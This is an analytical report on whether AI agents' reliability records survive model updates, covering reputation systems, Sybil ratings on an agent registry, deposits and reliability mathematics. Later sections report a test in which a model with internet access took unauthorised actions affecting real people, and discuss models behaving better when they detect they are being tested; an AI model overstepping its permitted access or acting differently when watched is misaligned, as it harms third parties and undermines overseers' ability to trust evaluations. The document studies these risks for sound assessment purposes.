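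Test credits would pay for an office to run a new agent on seed tasks, such as old invoices, where mistakes waste only the time needed to examine them. Airbnb's experience suggests giving the credits to offices that test agents that have little or no work, rather than to users of agents that are already finding customers. Offices should have to publish the results, good or bad, to receive the credits, since otherwise only the office that ran the test would learn from it. This is still a proposal, and the Airbnb experiment supports only the advice about where not to spend the money.

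Publicly funded evaluation has the best evidence behind it, because it resembles what Pallais did. A public body would pay for the first trials of new agents, including those from unknown makers, and publish detailed results. If it couldn't afford to test every agent, it could choose some at random. No small office would pay for these trials alone, but the body would only have to pay once for results that every office could use. However, Pallais's workers did real jobs for a real employer, and a public test may be less informative about how an agent would perform on a particular office's work. Her results make the idea promising for agents but don't show that it would work.

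Shared outcome data would let the hundred small offices split the trials. If 20 of them each gave the newcomer one invoice, each could expect 0.065 extra failures from the trial and 0.35 fewer failures over its next ten invoices. All 20 would gain, so in principle nobody would need a subsidy. However, an office that contributed nothing would avoid the same 0.35 failures without taking any risk, and if every office held back for that reason, there would be no data to share.

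The offices could solve this by sharing the results only with those that had run a trial. An office that didn't contribute would then learn nothing, and contributing would be worth more than five times what it cost. This is also only a proposal, and it needs enough offices with similar invoices and a way to confirm that each member ran the trial it reported.

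## Whether a record carries over when the model changes

A trial's results describe the version of the agent that did the work. The developer may later replace that version and keep the name, and the office then has to decide how much of the old record still counts. Its decision also affects rival agents, because an updated incumbent that keeps its whole record avoids the cold start that a newcomer of the same quality has to go through.

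### What can change under one name

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, divide an agent into six parts that can each be replaced separately. These are the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that organises its steps, its stored memory, its instructions, the tools it may use, and the context in which it runs. In the invoice office, the developer might retrain the weights, the manager might rewrite the instruction about part deliveries, and the IT department might give the agent access to suppliers' bank details, all without changing the agent's name.

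Changes that don't alter a model's weights can still have large effects. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, attackers planted false memories in agents just by sending them queries, with a 98.2% success rate. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that keeping a persona's description in a long-running agent's context isn't enough to keep the agent in that persona.

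Agents with different names can also run on the same model. Most agents in a 2025 index that Hu and colleagues cite run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Two rival invoice agents may therefore differ only in their instructions and tools. One update could then harm both on the same day, and a manager could not escape it by switching from one to the other.

### Updates that break working tasks

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou documented an early case of an update changing a model's performance. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The June version of GPT-4 also put formatting marks around its code, so programs that ran its output directly often failed, even when the code was fine.

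An average can hide this sort of damage. Suppose the office runs the old and new versions on the same 200 invoices, and the old one gets 180 right and the new one 184. The new version may have fixed four errors and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 14 and made ten new ones. The success rate rises from 90% to 92% either way, but in the second case staff who know where the old version went wrong will look for errors in the wrong places.

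The office should therefore list the invoices that went from right to wrong. It should also run the old version a second time, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the second run gets nine of the 180 wrong, the ten new failures are about what chance would produce. If the second run gets none wrong and all ten new failures involve foreign currencies, the office can discard the record for foreign-currency invoices and keep more of it for the rest.

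### Keep the record, reset it or discount it

Suppose the old version had 980 successes in 1,000 tasks, and the new one has 17 in 20. If the office keeps the whole record, it adds the two together and gets 997/1,020, or 97.7%. If it resets the record, it has only 17/20, or 85%. Between these, it can give each old result a weight *w*:

estimate = (*w* × old successes + new successes) / (*w* × old tasks + new tasks)

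With a *w* of one-tenth, the old record counts as 98 successes in 100 tasks, and the estimate is 115/120, or 95.8%. The table shows how the three rules respond to other results from the new version.

| New version's results | Keep everything | One-tenth weight | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 50% |
| 17 in 20 | 97.7% | 95.8% | 85% |
| 85 in 100 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 85% |
| 425 in 500 | 93.7% | 87.2% | 85% |

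If the new version's true success rate is 85% and a rival's is 95%, a manager who keeps the full record will stay with the updated agent for about 300 tasks, and the agent will make about 30 more errors than the rival would have. With the one-tenth weight, the manager switches after about 30 tasks and three extra errors. A reset leads to an even faster switch, but it can also keep a good update from being used. One early failure would put the estimated rate of a version with a true rate of 98% far below the rival's. Even without a failure, under the flat prior that version would need 19 straight successes to overtake a rival rated at 95%.

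The right weight depends on how much updates usually change the success rate. A prior of 98 successes and 2 failures has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so the one-tenth weight suits a developer whose updates typically change the rate by about that much. If they typically change it by 5 points, the old record should count as only about seven tasks, however long it is. The estimate after 17 successes in 20 tasks is then 88%. An office that has been through several updates can measure these changes from its own records.

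A fixed weight also gives the old record the same influence however surprising the new results are. An agent with a true success rate of 98% would fail three or more tasks in 20 less than 1% of the time, so three failures are evidence that the update changed something. Suppose the manager initially thought there was a 90% chance that the rate was still 98% and a 10% chance that it had changed, with every new rate equally likely. After 17 successes in 20, the chance that it has changed rises to 45%, and the estimated success rate is 90.7%. After 20 successes in 20, the chance of a change would fall below 1%, and the estimate would stay at about 98%. With this method, the old record still counts after a harmless update and counts much less after a harmful one, but the manager has to judge beforehand how often updates do harm.

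Resetting the record is safest when the agent gains a new power, such as paying suppliers directly, because the old record contains no such tasks. A router's forgetting factor can't replace these rules because it doesn't account for updates.

### What confidence in an improvement is worth

Developers usually present an update as an improvement. If the manager believes them, applying the old version's whole record to the new one seems cautious, since the new version should do at least as well. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines this reasoning for safety-critical software, such as a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

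They write *c* for the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. They then calculate the worst expected failure rate that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. If the old system's failure rate is known to be *p*, the worst case before any testing is

1 − *c*(1 − *p*)

With a *p* of 1 in 1,000 and a *c* of 90%, this is just over 10%. Almost all of it comes from the remaining 10% doubt, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that a system worse than *p* would fail every time.

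A few tests rule out the extreme cases. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Ten tests without a failure bring the new system's worst expected failure rate down to about 1 in 200, and 1,000 tests bring it close to 1 in 1,000. It can never fall below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new system passes and however sure the assessor is that it is no worse. This is because the old system's rate may have been only just below 1 in 1,000, and the new system may be no better.

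To claim more, the assessor must say how likely it is that the old system was much better than that limit. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor describes the old system's failure rate with a Beta distribution that averages about 1 in 1,000. The first two rows of the table show their worst cases, and the third shows the result of an ordinary Bayesian update that uses the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. All figures are expected failures per million uses.

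| Assumption about the new system | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure it is no worse | 645 | 237 | 114 |
| Certain it is no worse | 500 | 138 | 26 |
| Old distribution used as prior | 473 | 83 | 9 |

Doubt about the improvement matters more as the tests accumulate. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is better, the worst-case average levels off at about 86 failures per million, however many tests are run. A standard calculation that ignores the old system needs 40,394 tests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below 114 per million. This assessor needs 100,000 to reach the same figure. The comparison isn't exact, because the standard calculation gives an upper limit and the assessor's gives a worst-case average, but it suggests that a doubtful claim of improvement may save no testing.

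The third row is surprising because even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse gets too optimistic a result by starting from the old system's distribution. Suppose the old system failed either once in 100 uses or once in 10,000, with equal probability, and the new one passes 300 tests. A system that fails once in 100 uses would pass them only 5% of the time, so the ordinary update nearly rules that case out and puts the expected failure rate at about 1 in 1,700. But if the old system did fail once in 100 uses, the new one could be an improvement and still fail once in 300. It would then pass the tests 37% of the time, and the expected failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000. The old system's distribution leaves out the possibility that the new system is improved but still mediocre, and such a system can pass tests that a bad one would probably fail.

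Whether a record carries over also depends on why the new version is expected to be better. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) compares several reasons for expecting an improvement. Adding an independent safety monitor justifies high confidence, because the new system should fail only where the old one did. Fixing a known fault justifies somewhat less, since fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Better development methods generally produce better systems, but a particular system may be an exception. Retraining a model's weights seems closest to this last case, because it can alter behaviour on any task. Adding a second check on large payments is closer to adding a safety monitor, so an office that does this has good reason to keep relying on its agent's record.

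The same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in a new setting. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a guidance component from the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5 because they mistakenly believed the new conditions would be no more demanding.

### Changes approved in advance

Some regulators come close to discarding a system's record whenever the system changes. Salako and colleagues write that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think it reasonable to object that this is too strict, because small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. French railway law instead requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before.

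The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer may want to retrain such a device often, and applying again for every change would take a long time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer ask for approval of future changes in its first application to sell the device. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

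The FDA issued an earlier version of this guidance in December 2024 and the current one on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The guidance also covers labelling, quality controls and the changes that still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

This procedure requires tests of the new version instead of assuming that the old version's results still apply. The manufacturer agrees on the tests before it knows how the update will perform, so it can't later choose only the ones the update passes. An approved plan to retrain a device on more scans also wouldn't cover using it to diagnose a different disease.

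The invoice office could write a similar plan. It might keep 200 old invoices, including 60 with missing order numbers, and accept a new model version if it gets at least as many right in each group as the old version and stops every duplicate payment. The office would keep the old version ready for a month. A new tool or permission would fall outside the plan and need a fresh trial. The plan depends on the developer announcing updates and keeping old versions available, so the office should put both in the contract. Hu and colleagues point out that providers routinely update models without notice.

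### Clean records that depend on weakness

Even if an update breaks nothing, a model's old record may be a poor guide to how the new version will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic reasons in part that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

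METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so the argument depends partly on what the models can't do. To that extent, a record of no disasters is weak evidence that a stronger successor will be safe. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 100, but is so limited that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. It does harm once in 100,000 tasks, so it has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without doing harm. If a more capable successor attempts harm just as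 often but succeeds half the time, it does harm once in 200 tasks.

Assessments that depend on a model's limited capabilities can apply to less capable models but not to more capable ones. METR's review (2026) of Anthropic's February report covered the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" automating AI research. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

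More access can have the same effect as more ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It could not have taken these actions without internet access, so a clean record earned under that restriction would not have ruled them out.

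*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better. But Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If the models recognised the test, their good results may not carry over to ordinary work.

The invoice office can partly separate ability from tendency by logging failed attempts. If the old version never tried to open the bank details it had no access to, the office has some reassurance about giving its successor access. If the old version tried 30 times and the system refused each time, its record of no wrong transfers depended on the access restriction.

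### The case against reputations for agents

Hu and colleagues go much further and argue that reputation systems can't work for agents built on language models. They say a reputation both informs people and corrects behaviour. Others record what someone does and then offer or withhold work, which gives that person a reason to behave well.

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for this loop. The rated party must keep one identity, its past behaviour must predict its future behaviour, and it must deal with the same community repeatedly. Both sides must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe it. Losing a good name must hurt the rated party, a new name must be hard to get, and onlookers must learn from what happens to offenders. They argue that people meet these conditions fairly well because each person has one lasting body that can suffer and can't be copied.

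Identity fails because an agent's name belongs to a container, such as an account or a web address, while its behaviour depends on the configuration inside, so an operator can swap the model and keep the ratings. Continuity fails because personas drift and instructions change. Punishment fails because the weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent learns nothing lasting from a bad rating, and because an operator can delete a badly rated agent and start an identical one in seconds.

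Hu and colleagues compare this to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, in whom distinct personality states act under one name. Courts have never settled who is responsible in such cases. The argument doesn't depend on this comparison. They conclude that a high score creates false confidence, and that society should constrain and monitor agents instead of rating them.

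*Synergy* (2026), a proposal for an agent that works with others on the open web, takes the opposite view. It argues that a lasting identity lets people delegate based on an agent's track record rather than its own claims, and that without one, every interaction starts with no history. Hu and colleagues could reply that a lasting name doesn't guarantee lasting behaviour. In practice, then, it matters whether someone can keep the configuration behind the name stable, or at least see when it changes.

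### Prediction without punishment

Much of the argument concerns using records to discipline whoever earns them. The invoice office mainly uses its log to predict errors, which requires far less. An engineer can use a brake pad's failure record to decide when to replace it, even though the record has no effect on how the pad performs. For the log to predict errors, the configuration must stay the same or change in known ways, the recorded tasks must resemble future ones, and someone must judge the results correctly.

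Fixed weights make an agent's behavior easier to predict, as long as its memory and instructions also stay under control. The agent can't learn from a bad rating, so punishment doesn't work on it, but it also won't grow bored or careless after 500 invoices. Its old results can therefore remain relevant for longer than a person's.

Hu and colleagues accept part of this. They describe a record used for prediction as "degraded", and they agree that a reputation system for simulated agents worked when identities and configurations were stable. But they also call agents' scores systematically misleading, because a model may behave well when tested and differently in real use. This is a good reason to distrust a record made up of tests. It's a weaker objection to checked results from the office's own work, although a rare trigger could still cause behaviour that isn't in the log.

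They also cite tests from *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) in which agents scored 0.0 for identifiability. *Agent Identity Evals* warns that small changes in a question can disrupt an agent's apparent identity. The result matters to anyone who wants an agent to have a stable self, but it doesn't measure how well the agent handles invoices. An agent could describe itself differently from one day to the next and still match purchase orders correctly 98% of the time.

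### Operators as bearers of reputation

A track record can discipline the company or person who runs the agent, even if the software feels no shame, because the operator loses money when customers leave. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models the choice between preserving a valuable reputation and cashing it in. Suppose a good record earns an operator $2,000 a month and would take six months to rebuild under a new name. Abandoning it costs $12,000, which is enough to deter a $5,000 fraud but not a $50,000 one. If the operator could rebuild the record in a week, the loss would be about $500 and would deter very little fraud.

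Hu and colleagues agree that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect this accountability to weaken as agents hire other agents, leaving the nearest human to take the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. In the extreme case, agents support themselves financially and nobody is responsible for them. They say such agents already exist, but an office doesn't have to hire one. It can insist on a named company that has signed a contract and can pay for losses. The objection is strong for anonymous agents on an open network, but much weaker for an office buying from an established supplier.

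How carefully an operator handled past updates also helps an office predict how the next version will perform. The weight of an old record depends on how much that operator's updates usually change the success rate. If past updates moved the rate by about 1 percentage point, a long record with 98% success should count as roughly 195 tasks, compared with seven if they moved it by 5 points. An unknown maker has no such history, so the carry-over rule can favour incumbents in this way too.

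### Binding a record to a configuration

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose attaching the record to the agent's configuration rather than its name. An operator could publish a cryptographic hash of the agent's weights, instructions, tools and memory. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Users would attach each result to that code, and if the code changed, the platform would reset the record and test the agent again. Operators could keep the contents secret with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

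This would make silent swaps much harder, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how fine-grained the binding should be. If the invoice agent saves a note after every task and the hash includes its memory, the hash changes each time and no record grows beyond one task. If the hash leaves the memory out, an attacker can alter the agent's behaviour without changing the hash.

A hash also can't show whether a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions produces a new hash, just as replacing the model does. A full reset after every change would throw away good evidence and punish operators for fixing faults. Hashing each part separately and choosing a carry-over rule for each would be better. An agent with a new model might keep one-tenth of its record until it passes a test on the 200 stored invoices. After a spelling correction it might keep the whole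 record, while a new payment permission might start with no record.

If the developer won't reveal the agent's configuration, the office can watch for changes in behaviour instead. *Position* (2025) suggests that if an agent persists from one session to the next, an observer should in theory be able to identify it by what it does. Suppose the office reruns 50 randomly chosen old invoices every week and investigates whenever the agent gets four or more wrong. If an unannounced update lowered the success rate from 98% to 85%, this check would catch it in the first week about 95% of the time. If the rate stayed at 98%, the check would raise a false alarm in roughly one week out of 50. It would miss a fall to 97% for months, and it couldn't detect a model that had become more capable of harm but handled old invoices as before.

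## Faked, bought and discarded records

A hash can tie a record to one configuration, but the record may still be false, and the operator may have abandoned a worse record under another name. Many online platforms let users take a new name for free. Economists studied how this affects newcomers long before AI agents existed, and their result limits how welcoming any marketplace can be to newcomers.

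### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. A member who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the full history attached to a name, but anyone can drop their name and take a new one for free. After each round, some members leave and the same number of genuine newcomers arrive.

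If names were permanent, everyone could treat newcomers well. A member who cheated would gain 1 point, but the next partner would cheat back, so the member would be no better off. When new names are free, the cheat can take one before the next round, which is known as whitewashing. Nobody can distinguish the cheat from a genuine newcomer, so the other members have to treat both alike. If they cooperate with newcomers, the cheat loses nothing and can cheat again every round. To deter cheating, they must therefore treat newcomers badly enough that a cheat who takes a new name loses at least as much as cheating gained.

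In Friedman and Resnick's solution, established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway. If a tenth of members leave after each round, established members must do this in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A cheat who returns as a newcomer then earns 1.11 points less in the next round than an established member would. Since the cheat has a one-in-ten chance of leaving before that round, the expected loss is about 1 point, which equals the gain from cheating. Genuine newcomers are treated the same way although they have done nothing wrong, and the average payoff falls from 1 point per meeting to about 0.95.

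Friedman and Resnick prove that when members occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than dues do. A gentler arrangement would be for everyone to agree to cheat forever once anybody had cheated. In theory, nobody would then dare to start, and newcomers would be safe. But a single mistake would end all cooperation, and in a large community somebody makes one in almost every round.

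Newcomers' dues take many forms. When people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the item. The low prices that new Taobao sellers charged may have served the same purpose.

Forced trials, reserved slots and generous starting estimates make a new name more valuable to returning offenders as well as honest newcomers. If a marketplace guarantees every new agent 20 invoices at $2 each, an operator whose agent does badly can list it again under another name, collect another $40, and repeat.

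Relisting also makes the starting estimate wrong. If new agents start at 85%, any operator whose agent has fallen below 85% gains by relisting it. Suppose 50 agents that succeed 60% of the time are relisted alongside 100 genuine newcomers that average 85%. The average new listing then succeeds 77% of the time, so a marketplace that wants accurate estimates has to lower the starting estimate for every new listing. An office that buys only from named companies under contract avoids much of this problem.

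### Invented customers on a public registry

An operator can also improve its agent's record by creating many false identities to rate or hire the agent, which is called a Sybil attack. The operator could instead earn good ratings by undercharging real customers, but inventing customers may cost less.

ERC-8004 is a public registry for AI agents that runs on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. On Ethereum, for example, 53% of agents had never linked to a file describing them.

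| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

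An owner can evade the ban on rating its own agent by opening another wallet. Reviewers don't have to prove they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever paid anyone with the type of payment that agents there usually accept.

One false rating is often enough to distort an agent's score, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and ratings can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an average gradually by adding perfect ratings. Raising an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ* takes *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) perfect ratings, rounded up.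 An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. The median agent with ratings on this scale needed just one. The registry's specification warns against unfiltered averages and leaves other services to calculate better scores, but they would have to start from the same ratings.

Xiong and colleagues looked for false identities by tracing each reviewer's wallet back to whoever first put money in it and flagging reviewers with a common source. Two strangers could have the same source if, for example, both had withdrawn money from the same exchange, so the proportions flagged may be too high. But the largest groups also behaved like automated accounts, giving the same scores and labels to one agent after another. Among agents that also had other ratings, those from flagged reviewers raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

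The study doesn't show that anyone lost money as a result, and little money was at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, though that is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry adopt one standard test of whether an agent is live, and fixed units and ranges for each type of score. It should summarise ratings with a median or trimmed mean, limit each reviewer's influence (one had rated the same agent 1,181 times), and require evidence that the reviewer used the agent. They also want the cost of a rating to rise with its influence, and a default filter that groups reviewers who share a funder. They leave testing these changes, including their effect on new agents, to later work. The grouping filter could hurt an honest new agent whose first five customers are departments of one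 company, because it might count them as one reviewer.

### When a good record is worth cashing in

An operator with a genuine record can abandon it too. In the earlier example, the operator weighed a fixed gain from fraud against the cost of rebuilding a good name. In the full model in *Tempting the Agent*, a better record also increases the amount the operator could steal, because customers entrust its agent with more money.

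Suppose customers entrust the agent with *v* dollars a month. Its operator can earn a fee of *f* on each dollar, or steal a share *θ* of one month's money and start again under a new name. The operator values next month's income at *β* times this month's. If reputations change very slowly, cheating pays when

*θv* + *R* > *fv*/(1 − *β*)

The right-hand side is the present value of earning honest fees forever. *R* is the value of starting again under a new name, which is negative if getting back into business costs more than the new name will earn.

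The paper's baseline figures illustrate this if we scale them so that the best possible record attracts $100,000 a month. The fee is 6%, the operator can steal 70% of the money the agent handles, starting again costs $5,000, and the new name attracts only $1,000 a month. With a *β* of 0.9, the new name's future fees are worth $540, so *R* is −$4,460. An agent that handles $20,000 a month could steal $14,000, compared with $12,000 from honest fees over time. The extra $2,000 doesn't cover the $4,460 net loss from starting again, so the operator stays honest. At $100,000 a month, theft brings in $10,000 more than honest fees, which more than covers that loss. Theft becomes the more profitable choice above about $45,000 a month.

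A better record therefore makes this operator more dangerous, because the sum it could steal grows faster than the value of its honest fees. This happens whenever *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*). For a more patient operator, with a *β* of 0.95, honest fees are worth $1.20 for every dollar of monthly business, compared with 70 cents from theft, so cheating never pays.

These figures probably make honesty look too attractive, since they assume that the new name's reputation never grows and that honest work costs nothing to do well. When the researchers solved the full model numerically, the simple condition was accurate for reputations that change slowly but less accurate for those that change quickly.

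The same comparison explains why a fraudster might do many small jobs honestly and then cheat on a large one. The operator that handles $20,000 a month would lose about $16,500 by cheating, counting its future fees and the cost of starting again. It could never steal that much from its ordinary work, but it could take $35,000 from a single $50,000 payment. A customer who looks only at the number of successful jobs won't see the danger, because 500 invoices for $40 count the same as 500 for $40,000.

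*AgentReputation* proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of work and noting how rigorously the work was checked. In its example, a customer needs a security audit of software that holds $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging jobs and ten audits, but only automated scanners checked the audits. Under the framework, the job goes to a newer agent with 50 debugging jobs and 30 audits that experts reviewed. This would help specialised newcomers, but a patient fraudster could earn the same record by doing 30 small audits honestly, so the record should also include the value of each job.

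### Deposits and entry fees

An operator has less reason to abandon a name if doing so means losing a deposit. In *Tempting the Agent*, the operator locks up a share of the money its agent handles and forfeits it for cheating. With the same figures and a *β* of 0.9, a deposit of about 8% would remove the temptation however large the business became. If locking up money costs 3% of the deposit each month, an honest operator gives up about 4% of its fees. In the model, honest operators also put less effort into their work when deposits are larger, because extra business is worth less to them.

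If a deposit is proportional to the money an agent handles, a newcomer's deposit starts small. *AgentReputation* suggests requiring larger deposits from agents whose records contain little reliable evidence, which would place the largest deposits on the agents with the least income. Someone must also decide whether an agent cheated or made an honest mistake, and a newcomer has no track record to support its account.

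A flat entry fee needs no judge, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it affects rich and poor differently. Suppose honest membership is worth 10 points, and a rich member cares a hundredth as much about money as a poor one. To deter a rich member from cheating for 1 point, the fee must be a loss of at least 1 point to that member. The same fee is a loss of at least 100 points to a poor member, who therefore never joins. A fee that deters a well-funded fraudster could likewise shut out a small developer while barely affecting an established laboratory.

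### Ratings backed by payments

If a platform accepts ratings only from paying customers, an operator can no longer fake them for free, but it can pay its own agent through a fake customer and lose only the transaction fees. In *Anduin*'s calculations, two cents in fees was enough to put a fake provider at the top of a ranking based on how much similar buyers had spent. A marketplace commission makes this more expensive. At 10%, faking 25 jobs at $20 each would cost $50, which is still cheap if the resulting record attracts large payments.

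If only paid work can be rated, an honest newcomer can't earn ratings by offering free trials. It has to find a customer who will pay for an agent without a record. A marketplace could soften the rule by accepting ratings from free trials that it arranged itself, because it would know that the customer was real.

### Endorsers who share the blame

An established member could instead vouch for the newcomer. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) proposes RepuLink, a system in which a newcomer's ratings also affect its endorsers. A newcomer starts with a portion of each endorser's reputation. An endorser that backs ten members equally gives each a tenth of what it could give one. If the newcomer later gets bad ratings, its endorsers lose reputation, their own endorsers lose a smaller amount, and so on up the chain. Good ratings bring rewards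 in the same way.

In a small simulation, two members had the same 60% rate of positive ratings but endorsed different people. After 30 rounds, the one that endorsed a well-behaved member scored about 0.87, and the one that endorsed a badly behaved member scored about 0.60. On data from two Bitcoin marketplaces, RepuLink ranked a highly reputable user above a disreputable one 81% and 85% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the best existing method. But the researchers decided who was reputable partly from the same ratings and endorsements, and the endorsements came from a separate consumer-review site.

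Their cold-start test is even weaker evidence. It showed that newcomers with well-regarded endorsers start with higher scores, which the formula guarantees, but not that these newcomers later behaved better.

A newcomer with no endorsers starts at zero. Endorsers put their own standing at risk, so they will probably prefer makers they already know, which gives established laboratories another advantage. An unknown developer might persuade a testing company to examine and endorse its agent, but would presumably have to pay.

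### The buyer's own network

*Anduin* makes fake customers expensive by counting only evidence that starts from the buyer's own payments. Suppose the invoice office already pays a data provider, and another business pays both that provider and a translation agent. These payments form a path from the office to the translation agent, and their size limits how much the path can add to the agent's rating. A fake customer can join the path only by paying a provider that the office already uses, and the fake customer's operator doesn't get that money back. The paper proves that a fake agent's rating can't exceed the amount its operator has spent this way, however many identities the operator creates.

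The Circle Research team tested three versions on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. For 813 buyers who went on to pay a provider they had never used before, the best version ranked that provider first 22.8% of the time, about the same as ordinary collaborative filtering (23.2%). Taking first place for all 813 buyers would cost an attacker $8,259 with this version, but only $358 with collaborative filtering. Less ambitious attacks would cost much less, at $291 to rank first for the largest buyer and $554 to reach every buyer's top 25.

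These tests measure how well the system predicts buyers' choices, not whether the buyers chose well. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's agent, so it doesn't cover an operator that serves real customers well for months before stealing from one.

The experiment can't show how long a newly listed agent has to wait for its first rating, because it left out every provider with fewer than two customers. A marketplace that hired only by these ratings would lock out new agents. To avoid that, it would have to set aside some work for unrated agents, and that work would also attract returning offenders.

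### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick's own remedy places the least burden on honest newcomers. A trusted body checks each person's identity and issues one permanent pseudonym per community. It can certify the pseudonym without seeing it by using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Because a cheat can't get a second certificate, members can cooperate with certified newcomers and distrust everyone else. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without excluding the poor.

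One company can run thousands of agents, so for AI the certificate would have to belong to the operator. A dishonest operator might still set up a new company, so the body would have to check who owns each company. An honest newcomer would have some paperwork to do and could not start afresh after a genuine failure. The certificate would also show only that a newcomer is not an old offender, so the office would still not know how well the new agent handles invoices.

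### Records earned under test

A record can mislead even if every customer is real and every result is correct. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves for customers. This can happen even when the operator is honest.

*AgentReputation* warns that agents fitted to well-known tests can pass them without being competent, and suggests generating new tasks for each evaluation. New tasks prevent an agent from relying on memorised answers, but the agent may still recognise an artificial setting from details such as invented company names or unusually tidy files.

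Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and that some behave differently when they write this. A model can also mention a test without changing its behaviour, or recognise one without mentioning it. The possibility that models behave differently when they suspect a test is central to the dispute between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute over why newer Claude models did better in cybersecurity tests. This evidence doesn't establish that most models behave worse with customers than in tests, or how much worse.

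More testing doesn't remove the doubt. Suppose the office thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent never makes duplicate payments, and a 10% chance that it avoids them in tests but makes one per 100 real invoices. Neither kind of agent would make a duplicate payment in 30,000 simulated invoices, so the results can't change those odds. The expected rate on real invoices stays at one duplicate payment in 1,000, although the rule of three would give an upper limit of one in 10,000.

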